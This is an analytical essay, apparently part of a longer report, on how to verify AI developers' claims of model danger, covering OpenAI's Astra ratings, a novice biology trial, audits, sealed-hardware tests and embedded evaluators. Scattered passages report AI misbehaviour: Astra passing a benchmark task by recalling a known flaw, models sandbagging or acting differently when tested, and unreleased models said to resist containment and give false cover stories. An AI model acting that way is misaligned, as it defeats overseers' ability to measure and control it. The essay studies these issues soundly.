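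The definition of High requires the model's help to be meaningful compared with the tools people had in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. A new model can therefore qualify without adding anything to what other public chatbots already offer, so a High rating doesn't show that the model's marginal risk is large.

Other companies leave at least as much to judgement. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 developers' policies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, often because its policy used words like "severe" without explaining how to measure them. The scores cover the written policies, which may differ from what the companies do. But outsiders can't check whether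 a company followed its own rules unless they know in advance which results would lead to which rating.

### Two rules and their mistakes

A developer can demand evidence of danger before it takes precautions, or it can take precautions until it has evidence of safety. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 out of every 100 new models are dangerous, and that two developers use the same tests but follow different rules:

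| Rule | Dangerous models flagged, of 10 | Harmless models flagged, of 90 | Chance that a flagged model is dangerous | Chance that an unflagged model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag a model only if the tests show danger | 5 | 1 | 83% | 5% |
| Flag a model unless the tests show safety | 9 | 27 | 25% | 2% |

The developer that demands evidence of danger misses half of the dangerous models. The cautious developer misses only one, but raises 27 false alarms. The cautious rule catches four more dangerous models but raises 26 more false alarms, so it is better if missing a dangerous model is more than 6.5 times as bad as a false alarm. That is easy to believe for severe harms, for the same reason that a small precaution can be worth taking against an unlikely disaster.

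"Flagged" means very different things under the two rules. An outsider who hears that the cautious developer has flagged a model should still think the model is probably harmless. But the cautious developer's reassurances are more reliable, because it clears a model only when the tests support that.

A claim that a danger cannot be ruled out also depends on how thoroughly the developer tested the model. A developer that ran no tests could truthfully make this claim about any model. The claim is informative only if the tests could have cleared a harmless model, and the best sign of this is that the developer has cleared other models with similar tests.

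### Astra's move to Critical

OpenAI based its 7 August statement about Astra on a few days of internal tests and expert opinion, and published no scores. But it pointed out that it had assessed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High and not Critical. OpenAI therefore didn't use the phrase about every model, so using it about Astra was some evidence that Astra was different.

The Safety Advisory Group's three options don't include "cannot rule out". The August position was closest to asking for deeper research while taking precautions early, which the framework allows when a model seems likely to cross a threshold. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and started monitoring everything the model did on its own. If OpenAI had waited for proof, that work would have continued under weaker controls for another three and a half weeks.

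On 1 September, OpenAI said outright that Astra met the definition of Critical, a claim with a heavier burden of proof. It now cited evidence, including the perfect ExploitBench score, results from the newer test it built because of contamination, and successful attacks on a browser and an operating system.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published two days later, showed that the worry about contamination was justified. In one ExploitBench task, Astra failed to exploit the intended flaw, then recalled a different published flaw in the same software and used that to break in. On the newer test, whose flaws became public after Astra's training data ended, it used two previously unknown flaws.

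The best evidence came from attacks on real software, where OpenAI's experts supervised for safety but weren't allowed to offer ideas. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours. The experts then realised that this copy of the browser lacked some of the public version's protections. They asked Astra to adapt its attack, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. It also took control of the operating system within 12 hours.

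But the system card also reports that Irregular, the outside testing company, saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, which the definition of Critical requires. Both results could be right, since OpenAI gave Astra web access and up to 64 copies of itself to work with, while Irregular tested it without public internet access. The two companies may also have meant different things by "hardened".

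OpenAI's own attacks still covered only two targets. The flaws that Irregular reported in browsers, phones and cloud databases came from a wider variety of targets, but not fully hardened ones. In September, an outsider could reasonably have thought that the claim was probably true and that OpenAI had responded to the remaining doubt by choosing the higher rating. AISI's Zero Energy test, reported in December, removed much of that doubt.

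### Biology, the hard case

Nobody can stage a biological attack to find out whether a model helps, so developers rely on substitutes, mostly questions about laboratory work. Testers can check an attack on a browser more directly, by trying it on a copy. The most detailed evidence about biological attacks is also too dangerous to publish.

For the High level in biology, OpenAI gave Astra four such tests. It set three of the thresholds at roughly the score that only the best fifth of experts reach, and the other at the experts' consensus answers. Because Astra refuses some biology questions, OpenAI also calculated what it would have scored if every refusal had been a correct answer:

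| Test | Threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving problems in virology experiments | 31% | 56% | 63% |
| Fixing errors in published lab procedures | 54% | 41% | 45% |
| Practical knowledge that few people write down | 80% | 63% | 90% |
| Fixing errors in unpublished lab procedures | 36% | 48% | 63% |

Astra passed two tests on its actual scores and three on the adjusted ones. OpenAI's adjustment changed its result on the test of practical knowledge from a fail to a pass, but the pass was probably deserved. Astra answered 38 of the 60 questions correctly and avoided 16, which OpenAI counted as correct. It got 86% of the 44 questions it answered right. If it had done equally well on the other 16, it would have scored 86% overall, still above the threshold. It would have failed only if the questions it avoided were much harder for it.

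OpenAI concluded that it should "precautionarily" treat Astra as High, and added that laboratory studies might change this conclusion. All four tests measure whether the model matches experts' knowledge, but the definition of High depends on whether a novice with the model could create a threat. A novice might not know what to ask, fail to notice a wrong answer, or handle the equipment badly.

For the Critical level, OpenAI used four other tests, which involve predicting how proteins and viruses behave. Astra missed the threshold on all of them, and OpenAI concluded that it didn't need to treat the model as Critical, even though it regards its test results as a lower bound on what a model can do. There are reasons to treat this level differently, since a Critical ability is less likely to begin with and the rating burdens the company much more. But OpenAI accepted a greater risk of missing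 the worse danger. It also called the thresholds for the three newest tests difficult to set, and it based them partly on a survey of 14 experts.

SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models for biological risk, also had mixed results. Astra got the highest score SecureBio had seen on the virology test, did about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol on a test about human pathogens, and did worse than Sol on another.

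Anthropic also has separate levels for help with known chemical or biological weapons (CB-1) and with novel ones (CB-2). It found that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. A headline that Opus 5.5 had "crossed Anthropic's bioweapons threshold" would be true of CB-1, but many readers would think it meant novel weapons.

### A trial with 153 novices

The most direct public evidence on whether chatbots help novices in a laboratory comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly chose 77 to have access to language models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as well as the internet, while the other 76 had only the internet. For eight weeks, the participants worked without human guidance on tasks that resemble the steps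 of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they tried to produce was harmless, and the models ran without their safety filters.

The main outcome was how many people finished three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models finished them (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The success rate with language models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with either a large reduction or a large increase in success.

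The trial had only nine successes, so a handful of people could have changed the result. If two more people in the language-model group had succeeded and two fewer in the internet group, the language-model group would have had six successes to the internet group's three, and the news could have reported that chatbots double a novice's chances.

Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates, about 19% with the internet and 40% with language models. At the rates they saw, they calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By the usual formula, an 80% chance of detecting it would take roughly 320 people in each group, about four times as many as the trial had.

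The main result is still weak evidence against a large effect. A result of four successes against five is about 2.4 times as likely if language models made no difference as if they doubled the odds of success. An outsider who began by thinking those two possibilities equally likely should now give the doubling about a 30% chance.

The group with language models did better on other measures in the trial. More of its members kept cells growing (69% against 55%), and it was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. After the trial, the researchers combined all the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that language models make success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% chance that the effect is positive. This analysis uses much more of the data, but it is less trustworthy than a planned test because the researchers chose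 it afterwards.

A 1.4-fold advantage at each step would multiply to more than fivefold over five independent steps. But the steps in the trial weren't independent, since some people are better at laboratory work, and the same statistical model estimates only a 1.3-fold advantage over the three core tasks together.

The trial also shows that a model can score well on tests without giving much practical help. OpenAI's o3, one of the models participants could use, scored 44% on SecureBio's virology test, while expert virologists averaged 22%. That score was well above the 31% that OpenAI treats as a warning sign, yet participants who could use o3 didn't finish the core tasks more often than those who couldn't. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model.

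But the models were from mid-2025, and later ones are much stronger. The participants may also not have used them to their full potential, as 40% of those with language models never uploaded a picture of their work. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case. Their trial therefore can't show that the High rating for ChatGPT agent was wrong, even though OpenAI launched that product while the trial was running. Even a perfectly measured advantage of 1.4 wouldn't show whether the rating was right, because OpenAI's definition doesn't quantify "meaningful" help.

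### What a good report would include

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models. Its 28 criteria cover details such as the number of questions, the exact version of the model, the elicitation methods and how well people do on the same test. Developers may leave out sensitive details if an independent body confirms that it has seen them.

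Two of the criteria are especially useful for interpreting a precautionary rating. The developer should state which scores would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous ability, and whether it chose them before running the test. It should also state what evidence would have changed its overall conclusion.

A test that can rule out an ability may not be able to show that a model has it. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice test on which science undergraduates score 60%. Solving real laboratory problems is much harder than answering these questions, so a model that scores below 60% almost certainly can't solve such problems, but a score above 60% is only minor evidence that it can. If a test is very hard, passing it is strong evidence of the ability, but failing it is only weak evidence that the model lacks it.

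Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, checked the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro against the standard. Seven of the criteria went unmet in all three reports. None gave a sample question, fully described its elicitation methods or specified what would have changed its conclusions. The reports came out in spring 2025, before the standard existed, so they are a poor guide to reports from 2026. The researchers also had the impression that reporting was becoming more detailed.

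Reed and colleagues point out that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on the version of the virology test in OpenAI's report. On SecureBio's harder version, in which a model must pick out every correct statement, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Someone who read only OpenAI's report could have wrongly concluded from its accurate figures that o3 was no better than o1.

Astra's system card does much of what the standard recommends, including giving thresholds, expert scores and two ways of counting refusals. But OpenAI writes that laboratory studies might change the High rating and doesn't specify what result would change it. A developer could also meet the standard and still give the wrong rating, because the standard covers only how well a developer reports its tests.

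### The case for precautionary ratings

Tests tend to understate what a model can do, and safeguards take time to build, so a developer that waits for proof of danger may not get it until an attack happens. Newman and colleagues therefore want thresholds with a margin of safety, so that a model reaches them before it becomes dangerous. They also want governments and independent researchers to help set the thresholds.

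In 2025, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an "early warning" level for cyberattacks, though not the level Google considered critical, and that the company had sped up its work on safeguards. This is more informative than only saying that a danger can't be ruled out, because it places the model between two levels.

A precautionary rating also removes an incentive for weak testing. If developers had to add safeguards only after proving that a model was dangerous, they could avoid the expense by testing less. When developers need evidence of safety to omit safeguards, weak testing leaves the safeguards in place.

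### The case against them

It can be almost impossible to show that a precautionary rating was mistaken, because if no attack follows, the safeguards may have worked or the model may never have been dangerous. More than a year after the release of ChatGPT agent, OpenAI's biology rating for Astra was still a precaution. A developer that likes to sound powerful also takes little risk by saying that it can't rule out a danger. The statement is nearly always true, so laws against false statements can hardly be used against it.

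Frequent warnings may also lead people to stop taking them seriously. Under the cautious rule in the invented example, a flagged model has a 25% chance of being dangerous, so four flagged models in a row would all turn out harmless about a third of the time. The rule would be working as intended, but many people would conclude that the developer was exaggerating the danger and might ignore the fifth warning.

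False alarms also affect ordinary users. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that Astra's safeguards could slow or stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security. OpenAI expected more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted.

News reports can drop the qualification. A company might say that it can't rule out a danger, a headline might say that the model "could" cause it, and readers might remember that it does. Small changes of wording matter even in careful reports. Axios wrote that OpenAI's Astra posed a "critical" cybersecurity risk, but OpenAI had rated the model's capability as Critical and claimed that its safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk.

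Developers could answer many of these objections and remain cautious by publishing a rough probability with each rating and naming the evidence that would lead them to withdraw the rating. OpenAI could promise, for example, to drop the High rating in biology if a larger trial with current models excluded a doubling of novices' success. With 320 people in each group and no real effect, the upper end of the interval would typically be about 1.8, so a trial of that size could test the promise. Vishwarupe and colleagues want a similar rule for claims of safety, limiting developers to what the evidence they have shared supports.

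## Verifying evidence that must stay secret

A developer with proof of a danger may be unable to publish it, because the proof would help people cause the harm. But if developers can withhold their evidence and still be believed, one with weak evidence can make the same claim as one with strong evidence.

A software exploit usually has to stay secret only until users have installed a fix. The developer can then publish it, and outsiders can check it against a hash commitment. But a demonstration that a model can help someone make a dangerous virus will still be dangerous to publish years later. The only ways to check evidence like that are to show it to a few trusted people or to have a machine check it and report the result.

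### Claims that shrink to fit the evidence

In May 2026, Vishwarupe and colleagues proposed a rule for papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. It mainly concerns claims that a model is safe, but it also covers claims that a model has crossed a danger threshold. Authors would list every such claim and state which version of the model they tested, under what conditions and with how much uncertainty. They would also choose a level of disclosure for each claim:

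- **Public.** The authors publish the test questions, code and marking rules, with enough instructions for others to repeat the test. The claim can then be as strong as any ordinary scientific claim.
- **Controlled.** A confidential panel or approved auditors examine the material, and the public gets a summary. The claim can be strong, but the authors must qualify it.
- **Restricted.** Nobody outside sees the material. The authors explain why, and can mention the claim only as background. It can't support a statement that a model has crossed a threshold or is fit for release.

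Suppose a developer claims that its unreleased model doubles a novice's chance of completing the laboratory work needed to make a dangerous virus. The developer's evidence is a trial in which half of the novices used the model and all of them worked with a harmless virus.

If the developer chose public disclosure, it would publish the tasks, the trial design and the number of people who finished. Outsiders could check the statistics and look for mistakes, but they couldn't repeat the trial without the model. A claim about a withheld model can therefore hardly ever fully meet the public standard. The published figures would support the claim that twice as many people finished these tasks with the model, which is weaker than the original claim about a dangerous virus.

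Under controlled disclosure, the panel could read the model's answers to the novices, try the model and judge whether the harmless tasks were a good substitute for dangerous ones. It would then publish a statement of 200 to 500 words. In an invented example from Vishwarupe and colleagues, the panel accepts a safety claim but lists three reservations: the AI judge that marked the answers disagreed with human markers about 8% of the time, nobody had tested the model with extra tools, and nobody had checked whether the model behaved differently because it recognised the test. Outsiders would learn much more from this statement than if the panel had only approved the claim.

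If the developer showed the evidence to nobody, it could credibly claim only something like "our internal results worried us, so we are holding the model back while we investigate". It could still withhold the model, but couldn't expect people to accept that the model had crossed a threshold.

The rule works well for safety claims, because an unsupported assurance can lead to the release of a dangerous model. It is riskier for danger claims, because outsiders may be unable to check a true and urgent warning. But the rule limits only how certain the developer may sound, so people can still take easy precautions in response to a warning they think is probably false.

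The reliability of controlled disclosure depends on who reviews the evidence. Suppose a careful panel approves 90% of true claims and 10% of false ones, so its approval has a likelihood ratio of 9. If one panel in five is too close to the industry and approves everything, the ratio falls to about 3.3. Vishwarupe and colleagues acknowledge that few people are qualified to do this work and that some have ties to the companies. They propose excluding reviewers who have collaborated with a paper's authors in the past five years, and having the conference assign reviewers so that authors can't seek out a lenient panel.

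The scheme would also start small, with at most five papers per conference, and conferences don't review the company blog posts and system cards where most danger claims appear. An outsider can still apply the shrinking rule to those claims. Anthropic's April claim to have found thousands of serious flaws would have shrunk to the 198 reports that outside contractors had checked.

### What auditors could check

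Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that AI companies should open their records to independent auditors, much as they already do for their accounts. The auditors would see confidential information and publish their conclusions. The proposal defines four levels of assurance, with very rough estimates of their cost:

| Level | Time and access | Cost | What auditors could still miss |
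|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months, testing several versions of a model and reading some internal documents | $300,000 to $600,000 | Abilities that are hard to bring out, and any deliberate concealment |
| 2, moderate | Months, with staff interviews, test records and partial access to the model's internals | $1 million or more | Secret training runs and sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years, with full access to models, records and staff | Several million dollars a year | Extremely sophisticated deception and tampered hardware |
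| 4, very high | Continuous, with several audit teams, surprise inspections and hardware checks | Several million dollars a year | Methods of cheating that nobody has thought of |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged that companies could already arrange level 1 audits and that level 2 would be possible by the middle of the year. They thought levels 3 and 4 might become feasible in 2027 if people invested heavily in the methods soon.

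The higher audit levels are mostly meant to catch companies that hide a danger. Catching a company that exaggerates one should be much easier. An auditor who asks a model to break into a system and watches it succeed doesn't have to rely on the company's written claims. To fake the result, the developer would need to know the task in advance or have skilled people secretly helping the model. New tasks make the first difficult, and the second would be a remarkable fraud. A level 1 audit might therefore be enough to establish that a model has the ability its developer claims, but it would be much weaker evidence that a model is harmless.

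A level 2 audit would help with claims that depend on many results, because the auditors would rerun some of the company's tests and could find out whether it had published only the most alarming scores. The audit would not easily show whether criminals would use the model or how much damage they would do.

Many contributors to the proposal work for organisations that do this kind of assessment, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they would gain from more auditing. They also know more than most people about what companies fail to disclose. The proposal notes that companies could fix problems before the auditors publish, which is good for safety but may make companies look better in published audits than the auditors found them.

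Seth and Sankarapu object that laws and policies now require evidence of things that testers cannot establish by watching a model's behaviour. For example, a model that conceals an aim throughout a test leaves the same record as a model without that aim. They base their objection on 21 laws, policies and other governance documents, but checked only four against the original legal text.

This objection matters less for most danger claims, which are about abilities. A claim that a model has secret aims is harder to verify, because a recording of one lie proves that the model lied but may reveal little about why.

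### Tests in sealed hardware

Some processors can run a program in a sealed area, where even the computer's owner can't see or change what it is doing. The technical name is a trusted execution environment. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, describe how to use one to run a secret test on a secret model:

1. The sealed area starts up, and the hardware signs a statement of exactly which software is running there.
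2. The developer and the auditor check this statement. The developer then sends in its encrypted model, and the auditor sends in the encrypted test.
3. The software runs the test and produces a single overall result.
4. The hardware signs a record that ties the result to fingerprints of the model and the test, and the record goes into a public log.

This would work well for checking a claim that a model is dangerous. The auditor could write questions that are too dangerous to publish, and the developer would never see them and so couldn't train the model on them. The auditor would never get a copy of the model. Outsiders would get a score that neither side could have altered.

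Sealed hardware could also allow the fair comparison that nobody managed to make in the Mythos case. Rival companies could enter their models in the same secret test without giving the models to each other or to the tester.

Cost and speed are still serious obstacles. Schnabl and colleagues tested a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B, a small public model. It produced 1.84 tokens a second in the sealed area, while the uncompressed model produced 202 on an ordinary graphics processor. At the slower speed, one attempt at a hacking task with AISI's smaller limit of 2.5 million tokens could take about 16 days. By the paper's own prices, the sealed version cost about 48 times as much per token. (The paper's headline figure of 21.7 matches the price without the sealing.)

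Compression also lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test from 58.9% to 51.4%, so testing a compressed model could understate a danger. Schnabl and colleagues expect suitable graphics processors to reduce the extra cost to about five times. But when the paper was written, sealing didn't work across several graphics processors, and the largest models need more than one.

Outsiders must also trust the company that makes the hardware. In the prototype this was Amazon, so anyone using the same setup to check a claim about Claude would have to trust one of Anthropic's main business partners. Running the test on several makers' hardware would make a false result harder to produce, but then a weakness in any one maker's hardware could leak the model or the questions.

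### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it. For an AI model, the secret is its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The developer publishes a fingerprint of the weights and can then prove that weights with this fingerprint produce a particular answer to a particular question. Checking the proof doesn't require trusting a hardware maker.

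According to *Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026), the question and answer in such a proof are public, and only the weights stay hidden. This would be fine for a mathematics test, but not if the answer were a recipe for a virus. The developer would then have to hide the answers too and prove that a marking program had given them a certain score, which would make the proof larger.

The proof also works for any weights that match the fingerprint and give the right output, even if they do hardly any real computation. A developer could, in theory, build a fake model that outputs memorized answers to a known test. The tester can prevent this by choosing the questions after the developer has published the fingerprint.

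These proofs have been extremely slow. *DiFR* (2025) reports that one system took about 44 minutes per token for the version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, or weights. With another system, zkLLM, a 2,000-token answer from the 13-billion version would need about 23 days of preparation and 18 days of proving. Today's largest models are far bigger.

Faster methods usually prove less or assume more. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured 388 seconds for zkLLM to prove one run of the 7-billion-parameter model. Its proposed alternative does most of its computation in milliseconds, but its guarantee depends partly on an assumption about how internal activity differs between models. *NanoZK* (2026) splits the proof by layer and aims to finish in minutes.

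*FlashProve-Next* (November 2026) presents a method for commercial AI services that proves only a sample of the model's calculations. If someone altered 5% of the calculations, a random sample of 100 would include at least one altered calculation more than 99% of the time. The computation needed for proofs may therefore fall quickly, although a long hacking attempt would need far more proving than a short answer.

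Neither sealed hardware nor a zero-knowledge proof can show that a test was a good one. OpenAI could have used either to certify Astra's 100% score on ExploitBench, and the certificate would have been valid even though Astra passed one of the tasks by recalling a published flaw. A certificate for a low score wouldn't show whether the tester had tried hard enough or whether the model had failed on purpose. When the questions are secret, outsiders can't judge how difficult they were, so they need someone they trust to vouch for the questions.

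These methods also solve a problem that hardly arose with Mythos, since few critics accused Anthropic of inventing its scores. Critics instead doubted what the scores meant and asked about false alarms and comparisons with other tools.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said OpenAI would do the same. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo stands to gain work from such arrangements, but the models involved were still inside OpenAI at the time, which supports its argument.

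Anthropic moved first, naming the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (18 September 2026). It acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what evaluators should see or how they should report it. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started work with employee-like access.

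OpenAI followed on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a research group) and Goodfire, a company that studies the inside of AI models. Their tasks and rights differ a great deal:

| Evaluator | Company | What it examines | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Its findings, with narrow redactions that it can publicly question |
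| SecureBio | Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report | What Anthropic approves |
| Accenture | Anthropic | Models' abilities, behaviour and safeguards | Less than METR can |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developers | Two reports, after OpenAI has asked for any redactions |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and error), and probably its monitoring | Not yet clear |
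| Transluce | OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | Its assessment, after a six-week pilot |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Models' internals during training | Some findings, though it works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

METR's terms at Anthropic are the strongest. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have office space, company hardware and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk teams. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings.

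SecureBio is in a much weaker position because Anthropic must approve whatever it publishes, even though it is the evaluator best placed to judge a claim about biological weapons, where the evidence has to stay secret longest. If SecureBio concluded that Anthropic had overstated or understated the danger, the public might never find out. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more freedom after the review.

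OpenAI's terms disappointed many safety researchers. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that the assessors' tasks were very narrow and that none of them could read the company's internal messages. Only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees, and Apollo had to involve OpenAI before any serious conversation with someone the company hadn't approved. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask it to approve more people and that it expected to deepen the arrangements over time.

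Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks that OpenAI chose credible groups but didn't keep Altman's promise. According to Apollo's account of its terms, which he quotes, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but can't ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so, and readers could reasonably be suspicious.

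Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that a team of six will spend four months at OpenAI. The four claims the team will check are all reassuring, for example that models have not tried to undermine their developers' control during internal use. This fits Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), which centers embedded evaluations on confirming or refuting a developer's safety claims.

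Evidence that refutes a safety claim can also confirm a danger. In November, unnamed employees told Mills that some unreleased models were hard to contain and gave false cover stories. Apollo will have access to selected unreleased models and to behaviour flagged by OpenAI's monitoring, so its reports could provide the first independent evidence on whether the employees were right.

But OpenAI's first round of assessments covers how its models behave and how well its safeguards work. Nobody is assigned to check whether a model is as good at hacking or biology as OpenAI says. These evaluators mostly look for risks that a company has missed or played down, so they may be less likely to notice risks it has exaggerated.

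Financial ties between evaluators and AI companies are a further complication. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for Accenture's evaluation work and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

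The objection is strong when Accenture says that Claude is safe, because Accenture's business depends on companies wanting to use AI. For the same reason, Accenture would be quite persuasive if it confirmed that a Claude model was extremely dangerous.

### What accords and laws require

In late September, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other large AI companies signed an accord at the White House that includes a voluntary pledge to work with independent auditors or evaluators. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI presents its new assessments as part of keeping this pledge, which it describes as a commitment to "independent assessments of our safety controls". An auditor of safety controls could truthfully give a clean report to a company that had greatly exaggerated its model's abilities, because exaggeration isn't a failure of the controls.

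California's SB 53 forbids false statements about catastrophic risk, but it relies mainly on the companies' own disclosures. Seth and Sankarapu point out that SB 1047, an earlier bill that was vetoed, would have required outside parties to judge whether models were safe, and that SB 53 leaves this requirement out. They count SB 53 among the laws that require evidence independent checkers can't currently verify.

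A lawsuit can go further than either. ITPro reports that California sued OpenAI in November, and that the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". In an American civil case, each side can usually demand relevant documents from the other, and a judge can let lawyers and experts study them without making them public. The state wants to prove a danger and OpenAI wants to disprove it, so people with opposite interests would examine the same secret evidence, which none of the voluntary arrangements offers. But a case like this can take years, looks mainly at past events, and may settle before the public learns much.

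The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them with standard, up-to-date methods. The EU's code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, also calls for independent outside evaluators, with exceptions such as when a company can't find anyone qualified. These evaluators would look for dangerous abilities, so their findings could support or contradict a claim that a model is dangerous as well as a claim that it is safe. However, the detailed results go to the EU's AI Office. The law also applies to models that companies put on the European market, so it may not cover a model that a developer keeps entirely to itself because it is supposedly too dangerous to sell.

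None of these arrangements requires a developer that announces a danger to have the claim checked. It would help to have a modest rule that the developer name an outside body that has seen the evidence and let that body publish a short opinion in its own words, without revealing the evidence. AISI's report on Mythos came close to this. A developer with good evidence would lose little by agreeing, so outsiders would have reason to doubt one that refused.

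## What later events show about a claim

Outsiders who can't see the evidence for a danger claim can still watch what happens afterwards. If a model is extremely dangerous, harm becomes more likely, so a year without harm is a reason to doubt the claim. It may be a very weak reason, because the developer's precautions may have prevented the harm.

### Why a quiet year proves little

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an outsider thinks a new model is 50% likely to be extremely dangerous. A dangerous model has a 40% chance of causing an obvious disaster within a year if the developer releases it to everyone, and a 10% chance if the developer withholds it. A harmless model has a 1% chance of being blamed for a disaster either way. After a year without a disaster, the outsider should lower the estimate to 38% if the developer released the model, but only to 48% if the developer withheld it.

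Withholding a model therefore removes most of the evidence that could show the decision was a mistake. A disaster would be much more informative, raising the probability from 50% to 91% even if the developer had withheld the model.

Outsiders can learn more from cases the precaution didn't cover, such as a rival's model of the same kind. They can also check the smaller predictions that a danger claim implies, without waiting for a disaster.

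### GPT-2 from February to November 2019

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The model had 1.5 billion parameters, and OpenAI had trained it to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. OpenAI published only a version with about a twelfth as many parameters. It called this decision an experiment and said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It also acknowledged that it had hand-picked the published samples and that even on familiar topics the model wrote reasonable text only about half the time.

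Some critics objected to raising alarm with little evidence. EFF, a digital rights group, warned that month about the risks of "hinting about dangers without backing them up".

OpenAI then released larger versions in stages. Solaiman (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, explains that the gaps between releases gave people time to analyse the risks and benefits as the models grew. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate how credible they found the text from the three larger versions:

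| Month in 2019 | Largest version OpenAI had released | Credibility of its text, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | – |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion (the full model) | 6.91 |

OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, published in August, says the company had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Nvidia had trained a model more than five times as large. Several groups, including Hugging Face, followed OpenAI's example and held back their largest models, but by November other developers had released models larger than GPT-2. OpenAI finished its staged release anyway, to give other developers a complete example to learn from.

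OpenAI's partners also studied how people might misuse the model. In one Cornell test, 72% of readers judged GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the New York Times. A person had chosen which of GPT-2's articles to show, as a propagandist might. A terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute trained versions of GPT-2 on white supremacist, jihadist, Marxist and anarchist writing, and found that they could produce propaganda for each ideology.

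OpenAI's software for detecting GPT-2's text caught about 95% of it, which OpenAI didn't think was good enough to use alone. If one article in 100 came from GPT-2 and the software wrongly flagged 5% of human-written articles, only about one in six flagged articles would be GPT-2's.

When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen people discuss using the model for spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money), but it hadn't found any code for this or any actual cases. It acknowledged that it couldn't be aware of every threat.

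### Was it crying wolf?

People often cite GPT-2 as proof that AI companies raise false alarms, and they are partly right. OpenAI was right that the model could write convincing text, but in nine months it found no strong evidence of the misuse it feared.

OpenAI's caution doesn't explain very well why GPT-2 seems to have done little harm in 2019. The 774-million-parameter version was public from August, about three months before the full model, and people found its text almost as credible. If GPT-2 had been very useful to spammers, some of them would probably have used the smaller version. But three months is a short time, and it is hard to tell whether a spammer wrote a message or generated it, so the evidence doesn't rule out some harm.

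It's harder to say whether OpenAI's claim was wrong, because the company hardly made a prediction. It wrote that people could misuse the model, but gave no probability and admitted that its decision might be mistaken. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told MIT Technology Review that the company was deliberately creating a historical example of how to handle high-stakes research. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, applauded the intention but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

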